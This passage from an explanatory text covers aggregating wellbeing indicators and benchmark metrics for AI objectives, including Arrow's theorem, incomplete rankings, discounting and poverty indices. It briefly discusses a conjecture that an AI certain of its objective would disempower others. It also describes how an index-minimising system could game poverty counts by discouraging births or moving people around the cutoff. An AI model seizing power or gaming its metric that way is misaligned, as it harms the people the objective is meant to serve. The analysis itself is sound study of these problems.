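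Whether the missing option matters depends partly on how often the decision recurs. Kim and colleagues distinguish between combining the scores within each run and combining the averages over many runs. If a city can alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from year to year, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4), so it loses nothing useful by missing that option. But a city choosing an airport site cannot alternate, and the average may not console residents who live through a year at zero.

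The example also shows a disagreement about what a system may choose when values conflict. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow only options that rank first under at least one admissible way of valuing them. If the admissible valuations are all weighted sums, his rule excludes (0.4, 0.4). Sen's test permits it, because no single alternative is better. A designer who has rejected weighted sums has little reason to follow Levi here.

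### Acting on the partial ordering itself

Some systems have to act without a person choosing each time. A cautious rule for them is to change course only for a Pareto improvement, an option that dominates the current one. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar principle, which he called inertia, for people with incomplete preferences.

Under this rule, the outcome depends on where the system starts. Suppose two cities have the same options, but one starts at (9, 1) for jobs and the environment and the other at (1, 9). If both could move to (6, 6), the system would reject the move in both cases, because one indicator would fall. The rule protects every indicator's current level, including levels that result from past neglect.

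It would also block most reforms. A change that is equally likely to raise or lower each of 31 indicators has about a one in two billion chance of improving all of them. If it affected only five, the chance would be one in 32. Measurement error would block still more reforms, because it can make a harmless policy appear to lower an indicator.

A permissive rule lets the system move to any option that is not worse than the current one. Suppose it starts with scores of (5, 5) on two indicators and can move to (8, 2). Neither option dominates the other, so it moves. It can then move from (8, 2) to (5, 4) for the same reason, and does. It now scores one point lower than it started on the second indicator and the same on the first. Moving to (8, 1) and then (5, 3) would lose it another point, even though it never accepts an option worse than the one it holds.

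This could not happen if the unranked options were equally good. If (8, 2) were exactly as good as (5, 5), it would have to be better than (5, 4). Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, illustrates the difference with a choice between saving a life and winning a cash prize. Someone who can't rank the two may still be unable to when the prize gets bigger, although a bigger prize is better than a smaller one. Treating unranked options as ties, as many programs do, therefore discards information.

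One repair is to have the system remember which options it has turned down. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, proposed that an agent should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. A system following this rule could still move from (5, 5) to (8, 2), but would then refuse (5, 4). It could accept (4, 9), which is unranked against both (5, 5) and (8, 2).

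A system that knows its future options can achieve the same result by planning. It compares the outcome of each sequence of moves, rejects any whose outcome is dominated by another's, then picks one of the rest and sticks to it. Unlike the memory rule, which needs no forecasts, planning fails when unexpected options appear.

The memory rule has its own drawback, because it makes the system's behaviour depend on its past. A system that began at (8, 2) is allowed to move to (5, 4), but one that reached (8, 2) from (5, 5) is not, even if (5, 5) is no longer available to either. If a minister would now prefer (5, 4), the fact that the system once gave up (5, 5) is a poor reason to refuse the move. Designers could have the system report such cases to a person instead of blocking them.

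How long a system should wait for an answer depends on why a pair of options is unranked. Sen calls incompleteness *tentative* if more information or thought could resolve it, and *assertive* if the reasoning is finished and still favours neither option. Waiting for more data can help only when the incompleteness is tentative. Delay can also do harm. In the story of Buridan's ass, the animal starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better, although either would have been better than starving. For the same reason, a system that runs a hospital during an emergency should pick a maximal option rather than wait.

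Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, offers a reason to involve a person in less urgent decisions even if they know no more than the system. People may care about how a choice is made, including who makes it. Residents might accept an elected council's decision to favour jobs over parks but object if a program made the same decision.

### Is there always a hidden index?

In his brief for IPSP, Fleurbaey argues that nobody can really decide from a dashboard without an index. Mutually consistent decisions reflect a ranking, which a numerical objective can represent. On this view, leaving the dashboard unaggregated only forces decision-makers to construct the index themselves.

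A practical argument supports his position. Suppose a minister moves from policy B to policy A, giving up $3,000 of income per person for two more years of healthy life. The next year she gives up those two years for $2,000 per person. The country is back at 70 years of healthy life, but income per person is $23,000 instead of $24,000. If she had used the same price per year of life in both decisions, she could not have lost that $1,000.

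The argument works if "consistent" means that the decision-maker chooses between every pair of options, makes the same choice regardless of what other options are available or how the choice arose, and never ranks options in a circle. These conditions already assume most of the conclusion, because choices that meet them come from a complete ranking.

Turning the ranking into a number requires one more assumption, though it matters little in practice. Suppose a government always put life expectancy first and used income only to break ties. Its ranking would be complete, but no single number could represent it if both indicators varied continuously. If life expectancy were rounded to a tenth of a year and incomes were below $10 million, an index could represent this ranking by giving ten million points per tenth of a year and one point per dollar.

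Sen rejects the assumption that every pair of options must have a ranking. He grants that a complete ranking would make decisions easier, but argues that this is no evidence that one exists. Choosing an option also doesn't show that the chooser considers it at least as good as the alternatives. Ashraf may save Nineveh because he has to do something, and inferring a ranking from his choice would attribute to him a judgement he didn't make.

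A defender of incompleteness can also point to the memory rule. A minister who followed it would have refused 70 years and $23,000 because she had already given up 70 years and $24,000. She would have avoided the loss without setting a price on a year of life. No index of the two indicators could reproduce her behaviour, because whether she accepts an option depends on what she turned down before. Fleurbaey's claim therefore fails if consistency only means avoiding sure losses.

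The economist Kotaro Suzumura, whose work Sen (2018) discusses in *The importance of incompleteness*, proposed a weaker standard of consistency. It allows unranked pairs but forbids any chain of options in which each is at least as good as the next and the last is better than the first. Suzumura proved that a ranking that meets this standard can always be completed without reversing any of its comparisons, usually in many ways. An index may therefore fit someone's judgements without being the one they use.

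Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had already developed a theory of this kind for choices under risk. In his theory, a better option always gets a higher number, but an option can get a higher number without being better. The same is true of scores from any index that rises with all of its dashboard indicators. Policy B scores higher at $1,000 per year of life because of the price the index uses, and the dashboard doesn't imply that ranking.

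For many AI systems, though, Fleurbaey is close to right. A program with no memory that always gives the same answer to the same pair of options, and never ranks options in a circle, has a complete ranking. That ranking implies a weight on a year of life, even if the program's designers think they have avoided setting one. They could find the weight by offering the program thousands of pairs and recording its choices, and it would be better to do this before deployment than to let an unknown weight determine decisions.

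Fleurbaey recommends a separate index, with its own dashboard, for every reasonable school of thought about social justice, including the egalitarian, libertarian, meritocratic and utilitarian schools. The Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report likewise recommended that statistical offices supply the data for several different indices. A system could calculate all these indices and act only when they agree, which would apply Sen's intersection approach to whole indices instead of weights.

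Even when neither of two options dominates the other, a system can rank them if the indices agree. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, study incomplete rankings for cases such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. For example, suppose two people's wellbeing scores are (0.5, 0.5) under one plan and (0.4, 0.55) under another. Neither plan dominates, because each is better for one person. But the equal plan has the higher average and the higher minimum, and it scores higher on every generalised mean with p of 1 or less, so people who disagree about which of these means to use can still agree on the plan.

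The schools of thought on Fleurbaey's list would agree less often. In his simplest libertarian index, a person's wellbeing is their income after tax divided by their income before tax, and those who lose the largest share to tax count as worst off. A new tax on high incomes to pay for rural clinics could raise the egalitarian index and lower the libertarian one. A system that required unanimity would have to leave the tax to a legislature, along with most other decisions about redistribution.

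## Impossibility theorems for combining dimensions

A system that acts only when all indicators agree will leave most decisions to someone else. It could decide more cases by majority, ranking one policy above another if the first scores higher on more of the indicators. This requires neither weights nor a common scale. But the resulting rankings can be circular, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based only on how each indicator orders the policies has a serious defect.

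### Indicators as voters

Suppose a city is choosing between three plans, X, Y and Z, and three indicators order them differently.

| Indicator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | X | Y | Z |
| Education | Y | Z | X |
| Safety | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on health and safety, Y beats Z on health and education, and Z beats X on education and safety. The majority ranking is therefore cyclic. A system that always switched to the plan favoured by most indicators would go from Y to X, then to Z, then back to Y, and would use up resources on each switch.

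Arrow wrote about voters, but his proof also works with indicators in their place. Take any rule whose only input is the order in which each indicator puts the options. With at least three options and two indicators, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of orders (*universal domain*).
- It ranks every pair of options, without circles.
- If one option is higher on every indicator, it ranks higher overall (the *Pareto* condition).
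- The ranking of two options depends only on how the indicators order those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No single indicator always decides the ranking (*no dictator*).

The reasoning is short for two indicators and a rule that doesn't depend on the plans' names. When one plan is better for health and another for education, the rule can't use the size of the gaps or any facts about other plans, so it must settle every such conflict the same way. If it ranks the healthier plan higher once, it always does, which makes health a dictator, and the same is true of education. The only alternative is to call every such conflict a tie. But that fails for plans with health and education scores of (3, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 1). The second plan conflicts with each of the others, so all three would have to tie, yet (3, 2) is better than (2, 1) on both indicators.

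Every practical method gives up at least one condition, or uses more information than the order.

| Method | How it ranks options | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of indicators | By which is higher on more indicators | A ranking without circles |
| Pareto dominance | Only when no indicator disagrees | A complete ranking |
| Strict priority | By one indicator, with the others breaking ties | No dictator |
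| Copeland | By how many options each one beats, minus how many beat it | Independence |
| Kemeny–Young | By the full ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons | Independence |
| HDI | By the average of scores between fixed goalposts | Using only the order |

The city's plans illustrate the loss of independence. Under the Copeland rule, X, Y and Z each beat one plan and lose to one, so they tie. Under Kemeny–Young, three rankings tie, each agreeing with five of the nine comparisons. Suppose the city adds a plan W that is slightly worse than Z on every indicator and comes directly below it in each order. Y beats W and X loses to it, so Y's Copeland score rises to 1 and X's falls to −1. Kemeny–Young now has a single best ranking, Y, Z, W, X, which agrees with 12 of the 18 comparisons. Both rules now put Y above X, although X is still better on two of the three indicators.

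This is a particular problem for an optimizing system, because its search produces many near-copies of the same plan. The choice between X and Y could then depend on how many copies of Z the system happens to generate. Designers can limit the problem by fixing the list of options before ranking them.

The European Commission uses methods of this kind to summarise dashboards such as its Social Scoreboard. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that these methods don't protect against a critical shortfall, because they ignore how far apart two options are. A plan that slightly improved health and education but doubled the murder rate would beat the current plan on two indicators out of three, so an optimizing system would have no reason to avoid it.

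### What the scales can support

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use just the order of countries on each dimension, so it doesn't show that every index is unacceptable. The HDI also uses the sizes of the differences between countries. Within its goalposts, it ranks every pair of countries, rises with a gain on any indicator and compares two countries without reference to a third. But its ranking depends on where UNDP sets the goalposts.

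Measuring the size of differences within each indicator is not enough to avoid a dictator. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, set out the known results for engineers who build automatic controllers for power grids and other shared systems. They require the ranking to stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the comparisons designers can justify. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, add the case in which each scale has its own unit and a true zero. Both papers are about combining costs to different people, but the mathematics also applies to indicators.

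| What designers can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Only the order within each indicator | One indicator decides |
| Differences within each indicator, with unrelated units and arbitrary zeros | One indicator decides |
| The same, measured from a fixed benchmark | Weighted product of the gains over the benchmark |
| Ratios within each indicator, with unrelated units and true zeros | Weighted geometric mean |
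| Differences across indicators, with a common unit | Weighted sum |
| Which of two indicators is at a lower level, but not by how much | The indicator in a fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |

The weighted geometric mean is the important case for wellbeing indices because indicators measured in years and dollars have true zeros but unrelated units. Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark characterised it for people's welfare in 1997, and Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch applied the same reasoning to environmental indices in 2004. Changing an indicator's unit multiplies all its values by the same number, which multiplies every option's geometric mean by a common factor and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

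Policies A (72 years of healthy life and $21,000) and B (70 years and $24,000) from the opening section illustrate this. The table uses thousands of dollars and equal weights. It multiplies the two numbers without taking the root, since the root wouldn't change the order.

| Calculation | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with life in years | 93 | 94 | B |
| Sum, with life in months | 885 | 864 | A |
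| Product, with life in years | 1,512 | 1,680 | B |
| Product, with life in months | 18,144 | 20,160 | B |
| Product, after subtracting 20 years | 1,092 | 1,200 | B |
| Product, after subtracting 60 years | 252 | 240 | A |

Switching from years to months reverses the choice under the sum but not under the product. However, the theorem determines only the form of the rule, not its weights. With more than about 83% of the weight on life expectancy, the geometric mean would rank A first in any units.

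The last two rows show that subtracting a minimum goalpost breaks the invariance. The subtraction replaces the true zero with a chosen one, and the ratios between the remaining amounts depend on that choice. In this example, any minimum above 56 years makes A the better policy. Dividing by the distance between the goalposts does not change how the product ranks the policies, because it works like a change of unit.

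Goalposts solve the problem of units. If statisticians convert both the data and the goalposts from years to months, the normalised scores stay the same, and even their arithmetic mean doesn't change. But the scores then depend on the goalposts, which are also chosen arbitrarily.

As the table of rules shows, the HDI has the same form as a product of gains over a benchmark, apart from its logarithm of income. This is the form of the Nash bargaining solution, in which the benchmark is the outcome if negotiations fail. Hall and colleagues suggest using a meaningful worst case for the benchmark, such as minimal service or the fallback policy. Designers of a wellbeing objective would likewise have to defend their minimum as the level from which gains should count, which is a stronger claim than that no country falls below it.

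Many indices instead normalise between the best and worst options in the sample, which also breaks independence. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two people's costs are (2, 4) under one option, (4, 2) under a second and (3, 3) under a third. After dividing each person's costs by their range, the first two options tie. If the third option's costs change to (1, 8), the ranges change and the first option wins, although the costs of the first two are unchanged. A system that generates its own options could thus alter the exchange rate between dimensions by adding an extreme option that it will never choose.

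Other averages require stronger assumptions about how dimensions compare. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), which applies these ideas to traffic, derives a family equivalent to the generalised means when everyone's savings share a common unit and are measured from a fixed reference. Designers who use any generalised mean other than the geometric one therefore have to claim that a score of 0.5 in health represents as much achievement as 0.5 in education. Using the minimum also requires a version of this claim, because it compares levels across dimensions.

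If designers can tell only which dimension is at a lower level, they can use the minimum or the median. The European Commission's Resilience Dashboards take the median of percentile ranks. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that five indicators ranked 90, 70, 60, 50 and 30 have the same median as five ranked 90, 90, 60, 30 and 30. A system maximising the median of five indicators could let two of them collapse.

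Invariance has a drawback too. Shilov and colleagues apply the weighted product to irrigation, where an official can't compare the value of water to different farmers. Each farmer then receives water in proportion to their water rights, regardless of how much their land would produce with it. For the same reason, the geometric mean divided the earlier budget equally among health, education and safety. These allocations are sensible if the units are unrelated, but wasteful if designers know how the outcomes compare.

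Richer measurement avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem if the comparisons between dimensions are sound. Surveys of what people would trade can give health and income a common unit, at least for small changes. But the theorems only establish which rule fits an assumed comparison, and an AI system will optimize using the assumed exchange rate whether or not it is correct.

### Benchmarks as elections

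AI developers face the same problem when they rank models on a *benchmark*, a standard set of tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks rank models by how often each one beats another on a task. Arrow's theorem applies to these benchmarks, and they fail its independence condition. In one example from the paper, two of three models tie. Adding a fourth model puts one of the tied models ahead of the other, even though the original three stay in the same order on every task.

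Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often this happens or how much it matters, so Zhang and Hardt measured it. For each benchmark, they measured how much the rankings of models differed between tasks and how far an irrelevant change could move the final ranking, then compared the two. For eleven benchmarks based on win rates, they added weaker models to a table of the top 20%. For seven based on average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones, which pulls all models' scores on a task towards the level of guessing but keeps their order.

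The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the ranking was. The correlation between disagreement and the share of model pairs that could switch places was 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for win rates. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

These are the largest changes a search could find, so ordinary additions would usually matter less. The random answers are also not as irrelevant as they seem, because they shrink the differences between models on a task. This has the same effect on the average as lowering the task's weight, in some cases by a factor of up to 100. The 0.96 correlation is therefore mostly another example of the earlier finding about wellbeing indices, that weights matter most when indicators disagree. But even with smaller changes that left at least half of the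 answers in each task correct, 13% of the model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still switch places.

The follow-up *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks with several metrics per task, using data on 23 language models answering questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Comparing each pair by a majority of the three metrics therefore ranks the models in a circle. At least one such circle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. With ranking by average position instead, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects.

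One sufficient condition for avoiding a majority circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is *single-peakedness*. This means that the options can be arranged along a line so that each indicator has one best point and gets steadily worse on either side. Suppose a city is choosing a speed limit of 30, 50 or 70 km/h. Safety is best at 30, fuel use at 50 and travel time at 70, and each worsens with distance from its best point. Then 50 beats both alternatives by two indicators to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters (here, indicators), single-peaked orders never produce a majority circle.

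Across many combinations of models and real metrics, 94% of the majority rankings contained no cycle, compared with 67% for random orders. But four of the six metrics were variants of accuracy, which almost always agree. With one accuracy metric and two for efficiency, the share without cycles fell to 81%. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, though in another 21, one option still beat all the others.

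When there is no clear winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. The shortlist excluded at least one option in 18 of the remaining 19 OpenML datasets, but it excludes none in the city example. W stays on the shortlist because it beats X on education and safety, even though Z is better than W on every indicator. A system that gives a person such a shortlist should therefore first remove any plan that another plan dominates.

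Restricting the domain works less well for an optimizing system than for a published ranking, because a test on existing options provides little evidence about the options a search will find. The speed limits fit on a line because they differ in only one respect. If the system can also vary road design, policing and bus services, it can create plans that don't fit on a line, including ones that form a circle like X, Y and Z. Designers would have to repeat the test on each set of options and decide in advance what the system should do if a set fails.

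### People's priorities against more of everything

So far each dimension has had one value for the whole society. When a system compares individuals whose priorities differ, ranking whoever has more of everything as better off can conflict with those individuals' own judgements, as in the previous section's example. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 2007 that this conflict is general.

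In an example constructed for this reference, Ann gives income three times the weight of health, and Bob does the reverse. Each pair of numbers lists income first and health second.

| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ann at (10, 2) is better off than Ann at (5, 7) | Ann's priorities: 32 points against 22 |
| Ann at (5, 7) is better off than Bob at (4, 6) | Ann has more of both |
| Bob at (4, 6) is better off than Bob at (11, 3) | Bob's priorities: 22 points against 20 |
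| Bob at (11, 3) is better off than Ann at (10, 2) | Bob has more of both |

The four judgements form a circle, so no consistent measure of individual wellbeing can satisfy them all. The same problem arises with other numbers whenever two people's priorities differ and their preferences are continuous. There is then some pair of situations, a and b, for which Ann prefers a and Bob prefers b. Because his preferences are continuous, Bob also prefers a situation slightly worse than b in every dimension to one slightly better than a in every dimension, if the changes are small enough. The same four steps then form a circle.

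Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy showed in 2003 that a similar problem affects redistribution. It seems fair to count a transfer as an improvement if it goes from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less, as long as the giver stays ahead. It also seems right to treat two outcomes as equally good if everyone affected does. But if Ann and Bob weight the dimensions differently, a series of transfers and equally good changes can end where it began, which would make the starting point better than itself.

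| Ann | Bob | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | (12, 4) | Starting point |
| (10.5, 2.5) | (11.5, 3.5) | Bob, who has more of both, gives Ann 0.5 of each |
| (8, 10) | (4, 6) | Each considers the new situation as good as the old one |
| (7.5, 9.5) | (4.5, 6.5) | Ann, who has more of both, gives Bob 0.5 of each |
| (10, 2) | (12, 4) | Each considers the new situation as good as the old one |

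Both transfers counted as improvements and the other changes as neutral, so the last row should be better than the first, but the two rows are identical. A system that followed both principles could take from Bob to help Ann, then take from Ann to help Bob, and record progress each time.

Designers have to limit either the principle that an index should respect each person's priorities or the principle that it should never rank someone with more of everything as worse off. An index with the same weights for everyone satisfies the second principle but overrides at least one person's priorities. Equivalent income respects those priorities but can rank someone with more of everything as worse off. For a system that helps one user at a time, the users' own priorities are the better guide, and the principles don't conflict because the system never compares users. An agency that distributes public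 money has more reason to use common weights, since it would struggle to justify taking from people who have less of everything to help those who have more.

### People first or dimensions first

Even if everyone has the same priorities, the order of calculation can affect the result. Statisticians can calculate each person's wellbeing and then combine the results across people, or combine people's results within each dimension and then combine the dimensions. The HDI uses the second method because it starts from national averages.

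The earlier example of two people who swap health scores shows the difference. On the JRC's 0-to-1 scales, their (income, health) scores are (0.5, 0.7) and (0.4, 1.0) before the swap and (0.5, 1.0) and (0.4, 0.7) after. An index calculated from the averages stays the same, although the second person now has both the lower income score and the lower health score.

Indranil Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu found in 2003 that the two routes agree only under very restrictive conditions. If both routes use plain averages across people, they agree for all possible data only if each person's wellbeing is a weighted sum of the dimensions. Such a sum again allows full compensation between dimensions, and the resulting index can't show whether the same people have several disadvantages.

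Calculating each person's wellbeing first doesn't guarantee that the index will reflect overlap correctly. In the table, each person's wellbeing is the geometric mean of their income and health, and the two people's results are then combined using different averages.

| Average across people | Separate disadvantages | Overlapping disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.612 | 0.618 |
| Geometric mean | 0.612 | 0.612 |
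| Harmonic mean | 0.611 | 0.605 |

With the arithmetic mean, the society with overlapping disadvantages scores higher. Good health adds more to a geometric mean when income is also high, so a system maximising this score would concentrate advantages on the same people. The same effect led the donor's system in the HDI example to send medicine to the rich country.

Using the geometric mean both across people and across dimensions makes the order of averaging irrelevant, but the score then doesn't depend on whether the same people have several disadvantages. This is why the inequality-adjusted HDI doesn't reflect such overlap. With generalised means, overlap lowers the score only if the average across people uses a lower exponent p than the average across dimensions. Designers who want to protect people with several disadvantages therefore need to set p separately for each average and have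 data on all dimensions for the same individuals. Poverty measures that count each person's deprivations also need such data, and choosing their properties involves further trade-offs.

### Objectives with different time horizons

Dimensions can also conflict because they involve different attitudes to delay. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved an impossibility theorem for this case in reinforcement learning. A *discount factor* sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, not on what the system did earlier.

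In the main example, an agent chooses each day between play, with a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and work, with a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

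The best plan is to play once and then work. But the agent faces the same choice the next day, makes the same calculation and plays again, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table. For the same reason, a system that discounts environmental benefits less than consumption could choose consumption every year and keep postponing the restoration of a forest.

The theorem rests on three main requirements. The combined objective must obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, it must be indifferent whenever every component is, and today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's. The first two make the combined value a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Moving one step ahead multiplies the future parts by their own discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, but a consistent combined objective needs a single factor, γ. This requires:

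**w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ = γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)**

If V₁ and V₂ can vary independently and both weights are fixed and nonzero, the equation holds for all values only if the discount factors are equal (γ₁ = γ₂ = γ).

To solve this, Pitis proposes letting the weights depend on the past. At each step, the system multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor, so it stores only one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned.

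This makes the system consistent by giving its first set of preferences lasting control. With a wellbeing objective, the priorities of the government that switched the system on would bind later governments. Pitis therefore also proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually mixes current preferences back into the weights. In a simulation where preferences changed over ten steps, one setting gave the first decision-maker 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, while later behaviour followed the new preferences.

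The problem disappears if every objective has the same discount factor. Designers of a wellbeing objective can choose a common factor, since an indicator has no discount factor of its own. But if they are combining the preferences of people who differ in patience, a common factor overrides some of those preferences.

### Uncertain objectives

Other impossibility theorems concern how many people should exist. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One argument starts with a small, very happy population. Making everyone in it happier and adding people whose lives are only just worth living shouldn't make things worse. If enough people are added, spreading welfare equally, at a level slightly above that of the added people, should be at least as good. The resulting huge population, with lives barely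 worth living, therefore ranks at least as high as the original, and a further small gain for everyone makes it better. Most people reject that conclusion, but no complete ranking can avoid it and keep all the principles behind the steps.

Eckersley is less worried about Arrow's theorem because he attributes it to constraints that may not apply to AI systems, such as being unable to compare individuals' preferences. This fits the results on scales, since designers can add comparisons that ballots leave out. Better measurement can't remove the conflict in Arrhenius's theorem, because the principles themselves are incompatible.

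His alternative is to make the objective uncertain, either by leaving some pairs unranked or by assigning probabilities to different rankings. Both approaches have limits, which also apply to the circle formed by Ann and Bob. Any three of the four judgements imply the opposite of the fourth, so a system that contradicts none of them must leave at least two pairs unranked. If the system uses probabilities, every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one of these probabilities is 25% or higher. In a circle of n judgements, at least one is 1/n or higher.

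Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking as their objective. He conjectures that a powerful system certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower others, and that an uncertain one would do so only if those others threatened a wide range of objectives. The theorems don't establish either conjecture. Even a system unsure which ranking is right could find that more money or control helps under nearly all of them.

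Uncertainty also leaves open what the system should do next. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better action. He considers none of them ideal. As with any incomplete ranking, the choice among them becomes part of the objective. If a system unsure whether to help Ann or Bob does nothing by default, both go without help whenever the principles conflict.

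## Counting deprivations as a target

National averages don't show whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled, so some poverty researchers count what each person lacks. In 1985, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley classed people in Britain as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster later developed a general method for counting deprivations, and more than 50 national statistics offices now publish official poverty indices based on such counts.

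### Two cutoffs

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, use two kinds of cutoff. The calculation runs:

1. Set a cutoff for each indicator. A person below it is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. For each person, add up the weights of the indicators in which they are deprived. The total is their deprivation score.
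4. Set a second cutoff, k. People who score at least k count as poor, and everyone else's score becomes zero.

The choice of k strongly affects who counts as poor. The *union* approach counts anyone with a single deprivation, while the *intersection* approach counts only people deprived in everything. Alkire and Foster object that with many indicators, the union approach includes most of the population, while the intersection approach leaves out someone who lacks everything except good health. In *Multidimensional Poverty & its Discontents*, Alkire reports that across 104 countries, the union approach would class 58% of people as poor and the intersection approach 0%. Most users therefore choose a value of k in between.

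The *headcount ratio*, H, is the share of people who are poor. The *intensity*, A, is the average deprivation score among the poor. Multiplying them gives the adjusted headcount ratio:

**M₀ = H × A**

If a poor person becomes deprived in one more indicator, H stays the same but M₀ rises. M₀ requires only yes-or-no data on each deprivation, so it can include things like cooking fuel that have no natural unit. It also avoids the HDI's dependence on goalposts, although its cutoffs matter just as much.

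### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

The best-known application is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP publishes with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre that Alkire directs. The index has ten indicators, and k is one third.

| Dimension | Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition | Any member under 70 with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
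| Health | Child mortality | A child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling | No member of eligible age has completed six years | 1/6 |
| Education | School attendance | A child is out of school before the age for completing class eight | 1/6 |
| Living standard | Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Living standard | Sanitation | Its toilet is unimproved or shared | 1/18 |
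| Living standard | Drinking water | It has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Living standard | Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Living standard | Housing | Its floor, roof or walls are inadequate | 1/18 |
| Living standard | Assets | It owns very few durable goods | 1/18 |

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion, or 18.9%, are poor. More than half of the poor are children.

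UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million, the first rise since the index began in 2010. Of that increase, 15.8 million came from applying newer population estimates to 95 countries that had no new survey. An AI system with this index as its objective would often have to wait years for survey data showing whether its actions had worked.

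The choice between minimising the number of poor people and minimising their share of the population would also matter. In Angola and Zambia the share fell but the number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. A system minimising the number could lower it by discouraging births or encouraging poor people to emigrate, without improving anyone's life.

### Two villages with the same dashboard

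Suppose an index measures two villages of four people each on four equally weighted indicators: nutrition, schooling, water and electricity. In the first village, each person lacks a different one. In the second, one person lacks all four and the other three lack none. The table uses a k of one half.

| | First village | Second village |
|---|---|---|
| Share deprived in each indicator | 25% | 25% |
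| Headcount ratio, H | 0% | 25% |
| Intensity, A | – | 100% |
| M₀ | 0 | 0.25 |

A dashboard shows the same four figures for both villages, so any index calculated from them gives both the same score. M₀, by contrast, gives a system a reason to keep one person from having several deprivations at once.

M₀ does this by counting the first village as free of poverty, although everyone there lacks something important. With the union approach, M₀ would be 0.25 in both villages. The headcount would be 100% in the first and 25% in the second, but the lower intensity in the first would exactly offset its higher headcount. In general, M₀ under the union approach is the weighted average of the deprivation rates on the dashboard. M₀ therefore responds to overlap only because k excludes some people's deprivations.

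### What a minimising system would do

A hypothetical town of 100 people uses the global MPI's weights and cutoff. Thirty people have a deprivation score of 6/18, exactly at the cutoff, and ten have a score of 15/18. The other 60 have no deprivations. An AI system has the resources to remove 30 living-standard deprivations, each with a weight of 1/18. It could remove one from each of the 30 people at the cutoff or three from each of the ten poorest.

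Removing one deprivation from each of the 30 lowers their scores to 5/18, so the headcount ratio falls from 40% to 10%. Helping the ten poorest lowers their scores to 12/18 but leaves the headcount ratio at 40%, so a system minimising that ratio would ignore them.

M₀ rewards the system for helping the poorest, but not enough. Helping them lowers M₀ from 0.183 to 0.167, while helping the people at the cutoff lowers it to 0.083. The same improvement counts six times as much at the cutoff because someone whose deprivation score drops from 6/18 to 5/18 is no longer counted as poor, so their whole contribution of 6/18 disappears. A drop from 15/18 to 14/18 reduces a person's contribution by only 1/18.

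Alkire and Foster (2016), in *Dimensional and Distributional Contributions to Multidimensional Poverty*, show where this jump comes from. M₀ is a mixture of the headcount and a measure of how far people's scores exceed k. When k is one third, the headcount makes up a third of the mixture:

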